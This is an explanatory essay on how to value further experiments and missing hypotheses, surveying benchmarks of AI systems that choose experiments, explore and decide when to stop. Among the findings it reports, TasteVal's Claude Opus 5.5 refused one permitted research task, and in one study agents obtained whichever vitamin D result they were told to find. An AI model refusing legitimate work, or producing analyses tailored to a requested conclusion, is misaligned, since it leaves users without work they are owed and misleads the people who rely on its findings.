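The sequential probability ratio test accepts hypothesis B when the likelihood ratio L of B to A reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts A when L falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise runs another test. α is the tolerated probability of rejecting A when A is true, and β is the tolerated probability of rejecting B when B is true. The actual error rates only approximately match α and β, because L usually overshoots the boundary slightly. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

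With α and β both at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Each result from a 70% test multiplies or divides L by 7/3, so testing stops when one hypothesis leads by four results. That takes 9.3 tests on average, with an error rate of 3.3%. A plan that fixed the number of tests in advance would need 19 for the same error rate. The best plan in the earlier example has the same form, but its limits depend on the prior probabilities and the price of a test.

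### Repeats share the instrument's faults

All these figures assume that each test errs independently. If an instrument adds the same unknown error to every reading, with standard deviation τ, and a separate random error with standard deviation σ, the average of n readings has a standard error of

√(τ² + σ²/n)

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the standard error is 1.12 for one reading and 0.54 for the average of 25. Averaging more readings cannot bring the standard error below 0.5.

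A system that ignores shared errors can overestimate the value of repeating a test. Suppose a calibration fault makes the 70% test give the same result every time on a particular sample. A system that assumes independent errors calculates that twenty repeats will raise its expected score to 97.7. All twenty results agree, so the system follows them with high confidence. But they carry no more information than one result, so its actual expected score is 70.

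A second test with a different instrument, also 70% accurate but with unrelated faults, does add the 2.6 calculated above. To value a repeat correctly, the system must estimate how much of the error the readings share. It can't learn this from repeated readings of one unknown sample, but it can estimate it by measuring a standard sample of known value or comparing different instruments.

### Measuring information instead of decisions

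Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world instead of reaching a decision. It starts from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

expected information gain = H(now) − Σ P(y) × H(after y)

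Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and the choice between A and B has an entropy of 0.72 bits.

| Test | Value to the decision | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0.72 |
| 90% accurate | 10 | 0.36 |
| One 70% accurate | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two independent 70% accurate | 2.6 | 0.15 |
| Detects B 16% of the time, no false alarms | 3.2 | 0.08 |

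A single 70% test provides some information, so a system that maximises information may order it when one that maximises decision value would not. The last row illustrates Whitmeyer's main result. The rare but decisive test provides about as much information as the single 70% test, yet it is worth 3.2 because it can change the answer. Even the first small amount of information has value if one chooses the most useful test for each amount. Radner and Stiglitz's result therefore depends on how one measures the quantity of information.

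Information can also be irrelevant. Suppose A comes in two equally probable versions, and "A" is a correct answer for both. A test that distinguishes the versions yields 0.8 bits on average, more than a perfect test of A against B, but it has no value for this decision. Designers can avoid overvaluing such tests by counting only information about the quantity they care about, as *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes.

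Planning only one step ahead can fail here too. Suppose two samples each contain one of two equally common strains, and we want to know whether the strains match. Typing one sample gives no information about this, but typing both answers the question. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) points out that the expected utility of two experiments is not usually the sum of their separate utilities. Rainforth and colleagues describe a newer method that trains a neural network on simulations to plan whole sequences of experiments. These networks have chosen better experiments than one-step methods, and once trained they choose almost instantly.

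### An instrument for something not on the list

Suppose there is a third possibility, C, which the system has never considered. The true probabilities are 0.72 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.10 for C. An imaging instrument would show C clearly, but would show nothing if A or B were true.

The system gives C a probability of zero, so it predicts a blank image with certainty. It therefore calculates that the instrument has zero decision value and zero expected information gain. In fact, the instrument would raise the expected score from 72 to 82, while the 90% test, which the system ranks higher, would raise it only to 81.

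Running more of the available tests may not reveal that hypothesis C was omitted. If C is true and makes results favoring A and B equally likely, Wald's rule still ends testing after an average of 16 tests and accepts A or B with equal probability.

Rainforth and colleagues describe the same weakness in experimental design generally. For example, Lindley's measure would not have helped the straight-line system described earlier, because measurements at the ends of the range give the most information about a line's coefficients, whatever the prior.

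*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* breaks prediction error into three parts: the gap between the truth and the best approximation the model can represent, the gap between that approximation and the fitted model, and a term that depends on whether the two gaps reinforce or offset each other. Choosing better experiments can reduce the second part and improve the third, but it can't change the first. In the paper's experiments, its method did better than methods that selected data only for its informativeness. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* reports that its method tends to do better than the standard one when the model is wrong, and about as well when the model is right. Both methods improve the choice of data, but neither would add C to the list.

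### Reserving probability for "none of these"

One proposed fix is for the system to reserve some probability for the possibility that none of its hypotheses is correct. Suppose it is studying the biased coin from earlier, which lands heads 60% of the time. It splits 99% of its probability equally between a 50% and an 80% chance of heads, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all other values. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, that 1% has risen only to 1.8%. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, it exceeds 99.99%. The fix works, but it needs a lot of data, because a hypothesis that allows every bias doesn't strongly predict any particular result.

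The calculation also depends on "some other bias" making definite predictions, but a hypothesis like "something else causes cholera" doesn't predict what a microscope will show. To value the imaging instrument, a designer has to guess both the size of the reserve and what the image would look like if neither A nor B were true.

The designer must also decide what an unfamiliar image is worth. If the system can't identify C, it gains only the ability to report "neither". Suppose a true report of "neither" is worth 30. The instrument is then worth 3 with a 10% reserve and 0.3 with a 1% reserve. Its calculated value is essentially the designer's guess, but even a rough guess is better than the zero it would automatically get with no reserve.

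### Checking the favoured model and following anomalies

A system can also check whether its favoured model could plausibly have produced the data, by simulating many datasets from the model and looking for ways the real one is unusual. This doesn't require a list of alternative models, but it misses errors that the existing data don't reveal, as with Farr's theory of cholera. Frequent checking also produces false alarms. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

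Checks are more useful if the system collects data that could make the model fail. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) scores a proposed experiment by how well it could detect a discrepancy between the model and reality. For the straight line, such a score could favour a measurement in the middle. But calculating the score requires a description of how the model might be wrong. Catanach and Das demonstrate the approach on a simplified mechanical system and an F-16 aircraft model, where engineers can describe likely errors much more easily than in an unexplored field.

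A third option is to spend a fixed share of the budget on anomalies, without first calculating whether each investigation is worthwhile. This resembles the forced exploration described earlier, except that unexpected results determine where the effort goes. It avoids the problem of zero probabilities. A system that investigated only when its own model predicted a worthwhile result might never investigate an anomaly. Suppose one anomaly in fifty reflects a missing hypothesis and the rest are instrument faults. Ten investigations then have an 18% chance of including a real one, and a hundred have an 87% chance.

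In the ulcer case, such a budget could have paid for checking whether the bacteria that earlier researchers saw were really contamination. It would have been less useful for a new instrument, since an anomaly has to appear in existing data before anyone can follow it up. The rule also doesn't determine how large the share should be. Checking for misfit and reserving money for anomalies work best together, since the budget ensures that someone pursues the candidates the checks find.

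### Surprise as a guide

A system can also look for results that change its beliefs, whether or not they affect a particular decision. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a research agent that does this. The agent receives a dataset but no research question, then proposes hypotheses and writes code to test them.

To measure belief, the agent asks its LLM, GPT-4o in the main experiments, 30 times whether a hypothesis is true. It asks another 30 times after showing the LLM the results of the analysis. If k of the first answers and m of the second are "true", the estimated probabilities are

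before: (1 + k)/32  after: (1 + k + m)/62

For k = 24 and m = 3, belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, which the agent counts as a surprise because it crosses 0.5. With m = 9, belief falls only to 0.55, which does not count. The original version also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief distributions before and after. A tree search then used the record of surprises to decide which lines of investigation to extend, while reserving some effort for less explored ones.

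Agarwal and colleagues tested the agent on 21 datasets from fields including biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, the agent's advantage over a greedy tree search disappeared.

In a separate study, people with advanced degrees in technical subjects judged the hypotheses. About 67% of the hypotheses that surprised the LLM, as measured by the change in its belief, also surprised the human judges. The figure was 11% when the search instead used the LLM's own statements about whether it was surprised.

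Rewarding surprise did not lead to more useful results, however. People's average ratings for usefulness were between 0.78 and 0.80 for all four rewards used to guide the search, and ratings for interest varied only slightly more. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that usefulness and interest are too subjective to guide a search. The ratings could also have a simpler explanation, which is that surprising findings are not especially useful.

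In the example with A and B, the better answer changes when belief crosses 0.5, so requiring that crossing brings surprise close to decision value. The two measures differ when the stakes are unequal. If the probability that a drug is dangerous rises from 1% to 20%, doctors may need to stop using it, even though the belief has not crossed 0.5. The February 2026 version rewards the size of the change in average belief, so smaller shifts can also earn credit, but it still does not include the consequences of being wrong.

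The size of the change also depends on how the agent combines the answers. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o 25 facts for and 25 against the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. Its belief dropped from 0.96 to 0.51, as if it had no prior view. Adding the two sets of answers gave 0.74 instead. This keeps the prior in the estimate, but gives 30 new answers the same weight whether the dataset has 80 rows or 80,000. The 2026 version lets users change that weight. It also lets the LLM answer "cannot comment", which distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence that points both ways.

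A result may surprise a model only because it was absent from the training data, even if specialists know it well. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding evidence from the literature to the measure. Surprise can also come from chance. If none of 500 tested relationships were real, about 25 would still pass a 5% significance threshold, and a search for surprising results would favour those that contradicted the model's expectations. Retesting on fresh data would help to remove these false positives.

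The agent measures surprise after running an analysis, which is practical when each hypothesis takes 75 seconds on average. A laboratory deciding whether to buy a microscope has to forecast the surprise instead. Kullback–Leibler surprise, averaged over the results a system predicts, equals Lindley's expected information gain, so it is again zero for the instrument that would reveal C.

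## How well do current systems choose experiments and recognise missing data?

AI systems now choose experiments well when people have fixed the goal, the equipment and the scoring method. In a test published in October 2026, one model outperformed the best human attempts at a set of AI research tasks. Models are less reliable at repeating measurements, gathering information that takes more resources to obtain, and deciding when to stop. None of the tests described here let a system ask for an instrument it lacked, so they can't show whether a system would recognise that it needed the imaging instrument from the earlier example.

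### Three kinds of request

A system that lacks evidence can request more data of the same kind, a new experiment with the equipment it has, or a new instrument. In the cholera case, more data of the same kind would be more of Farr's death records. The new experiment would be Snow's comparison of two water companies' customers, and the new instruments would be the microscopes and culture dishes that identified the organism.

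More readings reduce random error. A new experiment can distinguish between hypotheses that make the same predictions about everything measured so far, and a new instrument can reveal something nobody had considered.

### Another reading, or a new candidate?

The simplest request for more data is another reading, and language models often misjudge when to make it. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory with 160,000 candidates, each a four-letter string representing a protein variant. Each model could make 60 measurements in 15 rounds. Each reading was the candidate's true value plus a random error of about 7%. Only 7% of candidates worked at all, and the simulator rejected requests to measure the rest. At the end, the model chose one candidate, and its score was that candidate's true value.

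Repeating a measurement is a better use of a slot when the candidates have similar values. If two candidates have true values of 8.0 and 7.5, a single reading of each gives the right order 73% of the time, and four readings of each raise that to 89%. If the true values are 6 and 3, single readings almost always give the right order. Karim and Keon used one artificial landscape, where good candidates had similar values, and two sets of real protein data with the amino acids renamed. The table shows the artificial landscape and one of the proteins, GB1. The best possible value in both is 8.76.

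| Agent | Repeats, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Repeats, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The script tries small changes to its best candidate and repeats that candidate a fixed number of times per round. Karim and Keon set the number after the runs, an advantage the models didn't have.

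On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign. The main cause seems to be a shortage of ideas rather than excessive caution. Three models repeated measurements too often, and giving them a running summary of their readings or a description of how the landscape worked barely changed this. A list of untried candidates reduced the repeats in all three, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between the two weakest models and the script. A system that keeps asking for more data of the same kind may therefore have run out of hypotheses.

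Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem and often picked a winner based on a single reading. When Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns using the last round for repeats, it recovered only about a quarter of the loss from picking the wrong candidate. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to a sensible balance, although its lead over the script on GB1 is uncertain. All five models worked without tools, so an agent that could write a program to analyse its readings might do better.

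### Do language models explore?

Researchers have also tested models on problems where a model must try an option to learn how good it is, much like choosing between an old and a new laboratory method. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that GPT-4 explored satisfactorily in only one of the set-ups they tried. In that set-up, they gave it a summary of past results and asked it to reason step by step.

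Models released since then still often committed early. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the highest point of a hidden curve that had many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. A script that spread 80% of its 36 queries across the whole range, then used the rest near the best point found, reached 94% of the maximum. GPT-5, without its reasoning mode, reached 85%. In another task, models searched a tree in which some long branches gave promising early rewards but improved little further on. GPT-5 scored 58% on this task, compared with 94% for a simple script. Turning on reasoning made the smaller GPT-5-mini worse at both tasks.

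Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the models' results. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that splitting can't improve on the best possible single run on these tasks, so the gain indicates how poorly the models searched in a single run.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) shows the same early commitment in a simpler problem, where an agent chose 50 times which of two other agents to give a task to. Across 30 runs, most agents settled on one partner within a few rounds and kept it, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard optimistic rule, the upper confidence bound, usually found the better partner. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that making a model's choices more random mostly changes how its behaviour looks, while the underlying strategy persists.

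Training may be part of the cause, because rewarding a model only for finishing tasks does little to encourage exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an unfamiliar environment agents discovered when they had no task to complete. Reinforcement learning on tasks reduced the share discovered by one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 28.5% to 18.8%.

A model's prior knowledge also affects which options it chooses. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose repeatedly among three options with different rewards. When the options had meaningless codes as names, two of the three models did about as well as the upper confidence bound rule. Austin and colleagues then presented the options as fields on a farm, naming the worst one "Productive Grassland" and the best one "Arid Desert". OLMo 3.1 scored 0.97 on a scale from 0 (always choosing the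 best field) to 1 (always choosing the worst). Rewards in this version did not vary randomly, so trying the desert once would have shown that it was better. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ignored the misleading field names but was misled by similar names when recommending clothes. Similarly, in the biology experiments described earlier, agents followed reversed evidence much more often when the gene names were hidden.

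The strongest models of 2026 can explore well, though not dependably. *ExplorationBench* (2026) placed ten systems in artificial worlds whose rules contradict the supplied manual. In one, a small programming language, the number 100 prints as 127 because the interpreter silently alters every whole number. Each system wrote test programs over four rounds, saw their output, and then tried to solve 70 new problems without running any code. The best run, by Claude Opus 5, solved 89.0%. Systems solved between 0.5% and 11.0% when they had the same number of turns but saw no output from the interpreter.

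The benchmark ranks each system by the best of its three runs, which hides many failures. In the programming world, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.0% in its best run and 6.2% in its worst. In 6 of the 30 runs there, further exploration left the system at least three points below a score it had reached earlier. Even when a system had correctly stated every rule that a problem required, it solved the problem only 73.4% of the time.

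*ExplorationBench* also reports that nine of the ten systems did worse in the programming world when they received the tests from their own best run instead of choosing tests as they went. This may be evidence that choosing experiments helps a system learn from them. But the comparison is between the best of three runs and a single run, so the best run would tend to look better even if choosing made no difference.

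### Better than the experts, with a fixed score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments separately from how well they program them. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU.

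Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies, to do the same job without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that reaches the best expert's final score in half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, which is equivalent to reaching the best expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result.

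The multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a given score. Multipliers for individual tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more, which the average doesn't show. For the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results matters more for premature convergence, and it has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

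Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the thirtieth hour in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 usually did little more than adjust the settings of their first working solution.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people who made the strongest attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

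More thinking between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made one version of Opus 5.0 keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict numerical results in advance and to list the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the interval around that estimate includes zero.

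All the tasks provide a quick and accurate score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of them, so the model had to work out what counted as progress. The multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of that drop, and the experts the model was compared with had known the rule.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. Anthropic tests something closer to that with a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The preferences also may not match how the proposed studies would turn out.

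### Testing where hypotheses disagree

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit rule for choosing experiments, which is to measure where the current hypotheses' predictions differ most. Suppose a system has measured at x = 0 and x = 1, and its candidate hypotheses are y = x and y = x². Between those points, the predictions differ most at x = ½, where they are 0.5 and 0.25, so the system should measure there. The straight-line system that kept measuring at the two ends would have discovered its error by following this rule, but only if y = x² had been among its candidates.

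The system therefore starts by building a varied list of hypotheses. A small language model proposes many, which the system sorts into families until new proposals stop changing the mix. A larger model then picks a main hypothesis, some alternatives and the conditions most likely to separate them. After each experiment, the system refits its candidates to many random resamples of the data. If the main hypothesis changes from one resample to the next, the system keeps testing it against rivals. Otherwise, the system switches to measuring the main hypothesis's constants more precisely.

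Kabra and colleagues tested this on NewtonBench, a set of simulated worlds with altered physical laws. PySR, a program that searches for formulas in a fixed dataset, made accurate predictions in 75% of tasks but found the correct formula in only 24%. LLM-AutoSciLab made accurate predictions in 82% and found the correct formula in 68%. In most of the tasks where PySR predicted accurately, it had the wrong formula, much like the model that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity.

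On a benchmark of enzyme reactions, LLM-AutoSciLab found 35% of the formulas, little better than the 32% found by a standard Bayesian method of choosing experiments. The Bayesian method did better on easy reactions with textbook formulas but found none of the hard ones, while LLM-AutoSciLab found 43% of them. This would be expected if the Bayesian method's list of possible mechanisms was too short. The Bayesian method needed about 60 experiments to match what LLM-AutoSciLab achieved in 20.

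These results came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so stronger models might do better with the same rule. But the simulators returned exact readings, and Kabra and colleagues did not model the noise, failures and costs of a physical laboratory. Like the value-of-information formulas, the rule assigns no value to a measurement whose only benefit would be to reveal an unlisted hypothesis.

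### When every test has a price

Medical diagnosis naturally involves deciding whether another test is worth its cost. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a benchmark for this decision from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A system starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions or orders tests, each at a price, until it decides to give a diagnosis. A second language model has the case file and reveals only what the system asks for.

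OpenAI's o3 model, running in a scaffold that Microsoft designed, diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly. Practising physicians averaged 20% and spent about a quarter more. In the scaffold, the model plays a panel of doctors, including one who watches the cost and one who challenges the leading diagnosis. Without the scaffold, o3 was nearly as accurate but spent more than three times as much, so the scaffold mainly helped by avoiding unnecessary tests.

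The physicians were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines. The cases were also published in a journal because someone eventually solved them, so a useful test always existed. The benchmark shows that a system can choose well from existing medical tests, but it doesn't measure whether the system would recognise a patient whom none of those tests could diagnose.

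Other agents have failed to buy information they needed. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), agents answered questions using sources with different prices. GPT-5.4 made 115 attempts at questions that required the expensive source, a deep-research tool, and never used it. It declined to answer in 45 of those attempts, so noticing that the evidence is insufficient and asking for more are evidently separate skills. Claude Sonnet and Gemini had the opposite fault. On questions that cheap sources could answer, Claude Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 99%.

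### Deciding that the work is finished

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, built an agent called Albert that must decide when it has discovered everything. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) tests Albert in five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth, and three to six instruments. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses, another runs the experiments, and a third, the Director, picks the next hypothesis to test and can end the search when it judges the theory complete. A run lasts at most 24 hours.

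Albert found every law in only two of the worlds, each time with a different model. In chemistry, it found all five laws with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found all the causal relationships with Gemini 3.5 Flash and missed one with GPT-5.5. In ecology, physics and genetics, it found at most three of the five laws with either model. These scores are the best of three runs and include no penalty for false laws, so typical performance was probably worse.

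Stopping too early may not explain every missed law. Rowstron and Chadha don't report how many runs the Director chose to end and how many ran out of time. But a Director has no list of the laws it should find, so a theory that explains every experiment so far looks complete, even if it omits a law that didn't affect any of those experiments.

ARIA also gave Albert a design problem in which it had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, with noisy readings and a charge for each experiment after the first 15. When the models could write their own analysis programs, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini found better materials on average but paid for many more experiments, and its programs more often exceeded the time limit. Letting the models write code or keep notes on strategy improved results surprisingly little overall.

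A different approach is to make the agent review its evidence before it can finish. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, first sorted the failures of a simple research agent into four types:

- In a *grounding error*, the agent makes a claim that its own data don't support.
- In an *exploration error*, it considers too few hypotheses or doesn't follow up a relevant lead.
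- In a *cognitive error*, it recognises conflicting evidence but keeps its belief, which is an uptake failure in the terms used here.
- In an *implementation error*, it has a sound idea but carries it out wrongly, for example by miscopying a formula.

The EpiCompass scaffold keeps a tree of hypotheses. After every experiment, it runs each hypothesis on all the data collected and records which observations support it and which conflict with it. The agent uses these records to update its confidence in each hypothesis. The tree also shows unresolved conflicts and unexplored directions, which the agent sees when it proposes something new. The agent drafts four hypotheses at a time and keeps the most promising.

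When the agent first tries to submit an answer, EpiCompass shows it the whole tree. The agent can then revise the answer, confirm it, or run more experiments if its budget allows. Its second submission is final. The table compares a simple agent with and without EpiCompass, under the same limits on experiments.

| Model | NewtonBench: correct formula | Enzyme reactions: exact accuracy | DiscoverPhysics: solved at first attempt |
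|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% → 60.9% | 64.2% → 79.0% | 0% → 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% → 53.0% | 87.7% → 90.1% | 6.1% → 15.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% → 72.1% | 69.1% → 85.2% | 0% → 3.0% |

On NewtonBench, EpiCompass also beat the best rival method with every model, by 5 to 9 percentage points. All three models still failed most of the time on DiscoverPhysics, where the task is to find the laws of motion of an unfamiliar simulated world.

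EpiCompass helped more with using evidence than with finding new ideas. Across 243 NewtonBench runs with Flash-Lite, cognitive errors fell from 15.7% to 9.5% and grounding errors from 25.1% to 19.8%. Exploration errors fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%, a difference of about five runs, perhaps because a system that records a gap in the evidence must still think of a hypothesis to fill it.

The final check seems to help, but the evidence is indirect. Yu and colleagues removed the parts of EpiCompass one after another, so they tested the check only in a version that already lacked belief updates. Removing the check from that version lowered NewtonBench accuracy from 57.7% to 54.6% and tripled the prediction error on DiscoverPhysics.

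These gains conflict with *The Little Scientist*, in which a worksheet for comparing predictions with results made an agent perform worse. One possible reason is that EpiCompass runs each hypothesis as a program and tests it against every observation, so a contradictory result stays on record even if the agent disregards it. Yu and colleagues used small, fast models, and stronger models may benefit less.

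### Closed loops in real laboratories

Fewer systems have been tested in physical laboratories, but some of them have followed a failed prediction with a different experiment, a step that agents often miss. Ross King's robot Adam completed full cycles of research on yeast in 2009, as he recounts in Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and Naval, 2026) describes a successor that uses a language model, which King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has since built.

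The system's hypotheses come from patterns found by a logic program, not from the language model. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*, the program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, and the patterns it found, combined with chemical measurements, gave 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The language model then designed experiments for some of them and translated the plans into instructions for the robots.

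The experiment didn't support one hypothesis, that glutamate protects yeast from formic acid. The robots had also used mass spectrometry to record which substances were in the cells, and the researchers fed these measurements back into the system. A statistical model then identified another compound, aminoadipate, as a better candidate. In the next experiment, growth in formic acid improved by about 7% for each extra millimole of aminoadipate per litre. If the researchers had measured only growth, they would have learned that glutamate failed but not what to try instead.

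The system also recognised when it did not need an experiment. It had proposed that proline helps yeast resist formic acid, but its database already held the relevant measurements from an earlier experiment that had used proline as a control. Those measurements contradicted the idea, so the system gave the new experiment a lower priority. This is the reverse of an uptake failure, and it depended on storing negative results in a form the software could search.

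People still set the scope of the research, moved plates between machines and replenished supplies. The instruments were in place from the start, and the hypotheses concerned fairly simple interactions between chemicals and growth.

People ran the experiments for two better-known systems, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that the systems proposed existing drugs for leukaemia and eye disease that then showed promise in tests on cells. After a drug had performed well in the first cell tests, Robin also proposed a different kind of measurement, sequencing the cells' RNA, to find out why. The results pointed to a gene that helps cells to export fats. This experiment was new but used existing equipment, since RNA sequencing is a routine laboratory service.

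### Designing an instrument

Software can already design instruments that people have not thought of. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published gravitational-wave detector designs found by an algorithm called Urania. Existing detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down long perpendicular arms and recombine them, so that a passing wave changes the pattern of light. Urania starts from a large, general grid of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts, and adjusts their properties and spacing to increase simulated sensitivity. The researchers collected 50 designs that, in simulation, outperformed a planned upgrade of the American LIGO detectors. Some of these designs had unfamiliar layouts.

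Urania solved a search problem for which people had supplied the parts, the physical limits and the goal. Astronomers already knew that gravitational waves exist and which frequencies they wanted to detect better. The algorithm did not have to examine data and conclude that no available detector could answer the question.

Albert could not have demonstrated that ability either, because its worlds were fully observable. The instruments supplied were enough to discover every law, so asking for another would always have been a mistake. ARIA could test for the ability by removing the one instrument that reveals a particular law. A good Director would then report that something it couldn't measure was affecting its results, and describe what kind of instrument might detect it. The same runs with the instrument left in place would show whether the Director asked for new equipment when it didn't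 need any.

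## When should a system ask for new data before answering?

A discovery system should ask for new data when the remaining candidate answers would lead to different decisions, the existing data can't distinguish between them, and an affordable observation could. It can usually ask and answer at the same time, by reporting its best current answer along with the observation that would change it and letting people decide whether to pay for that observation.

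### The case for asking

Terence Tao told Patel in March 2026 that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless. A single problem can now attract thousands of candidate theories, and the capacity to check them is scarce. Scientists can usually reach a consensus on one paper within a few years, he said, but they can't do this for a thousand papers a day. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise reports that agents have made conjectures easy to produce, while refuting them remains slow and costly.

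*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that more analysis of the same data is a poor substitute for a test. When an agent writes software, each failed test eliminates a wrong program. But an agent analysing a fixed dataset can keep changing which people to include and which variables to adjust for, and each version may add another plausible explanation without eliminating any.

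Fa and Culjak gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood were less depressed, and the other to find no link. Both agents had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, and both got the result they were told to find. The first found that scores on a depression questionnaire fell by 0.045 points for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre (p = 0.0006). The second found a rise of 0.005 points for the same increase (p = 0.855).

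The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent's 95% interval, −0.050 to 0.060, includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule that effect out. More importantly, neither analysis could show whether vitamin D affects mood, because healthy people may simply spend more time in the sun. A trial that assigns vitamin D at random can show this. One such trial, reported in 2020, followed more than 18,000 older Americans for about five years and found no effect on depression. An agent facing this question should look for that trial before requesting a new one.

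Fa and Culjak want an agent to present its best attempt to refute any claim it makes without an experiment. Agents have made such attempts easy too, so there is less excuse for omitting them. But an attempt that only reanalyses existing data can't replace an experiment designed to distinguish between the competing explanations.

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI systems may predict so well that nobody asks for new data. If AI improves the predictions of a flawed theory, as epicycles did for the Earth-centred system, researchers may keep the theory for longer. Djajadikerta calls this "hypernormal science", in which prediction keeps improving while the ability to ask new kinds of question weakens. This is only partly an argument for collecting data, because the astronomers in Narayanan and Kapoor's example needed a new theory, and more observations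 of the same kind would mostly have led to more epicycles. An observation helps if it tests the theory where it is most likely to fail.

### The case for using what exists

Existing data can also hold far more than anyone has extracted. Patel suggested to Tao that many fields have a "deductive overhang" of conclusions that nobody has yet drawn from the evidence, and Tao agreed that researchers make too little use of it. Tao's example was a study of how often scientists read the papers they cite. The researchers counted how often later papers repeated typing errors in references, a sign that someone had copied the reference without checking it. A system that immediately asked for a new survey would have missed this method.

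In a more ambitious case described by Google DeepMind, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. Before they had published the result, he described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist system. Within two days it returned five explanations, with the team's own at the top. At the start of the project, the team could have used that list to decide what to test first, but they would still have needed experiments to know that the first explanation was right and the other four were not.

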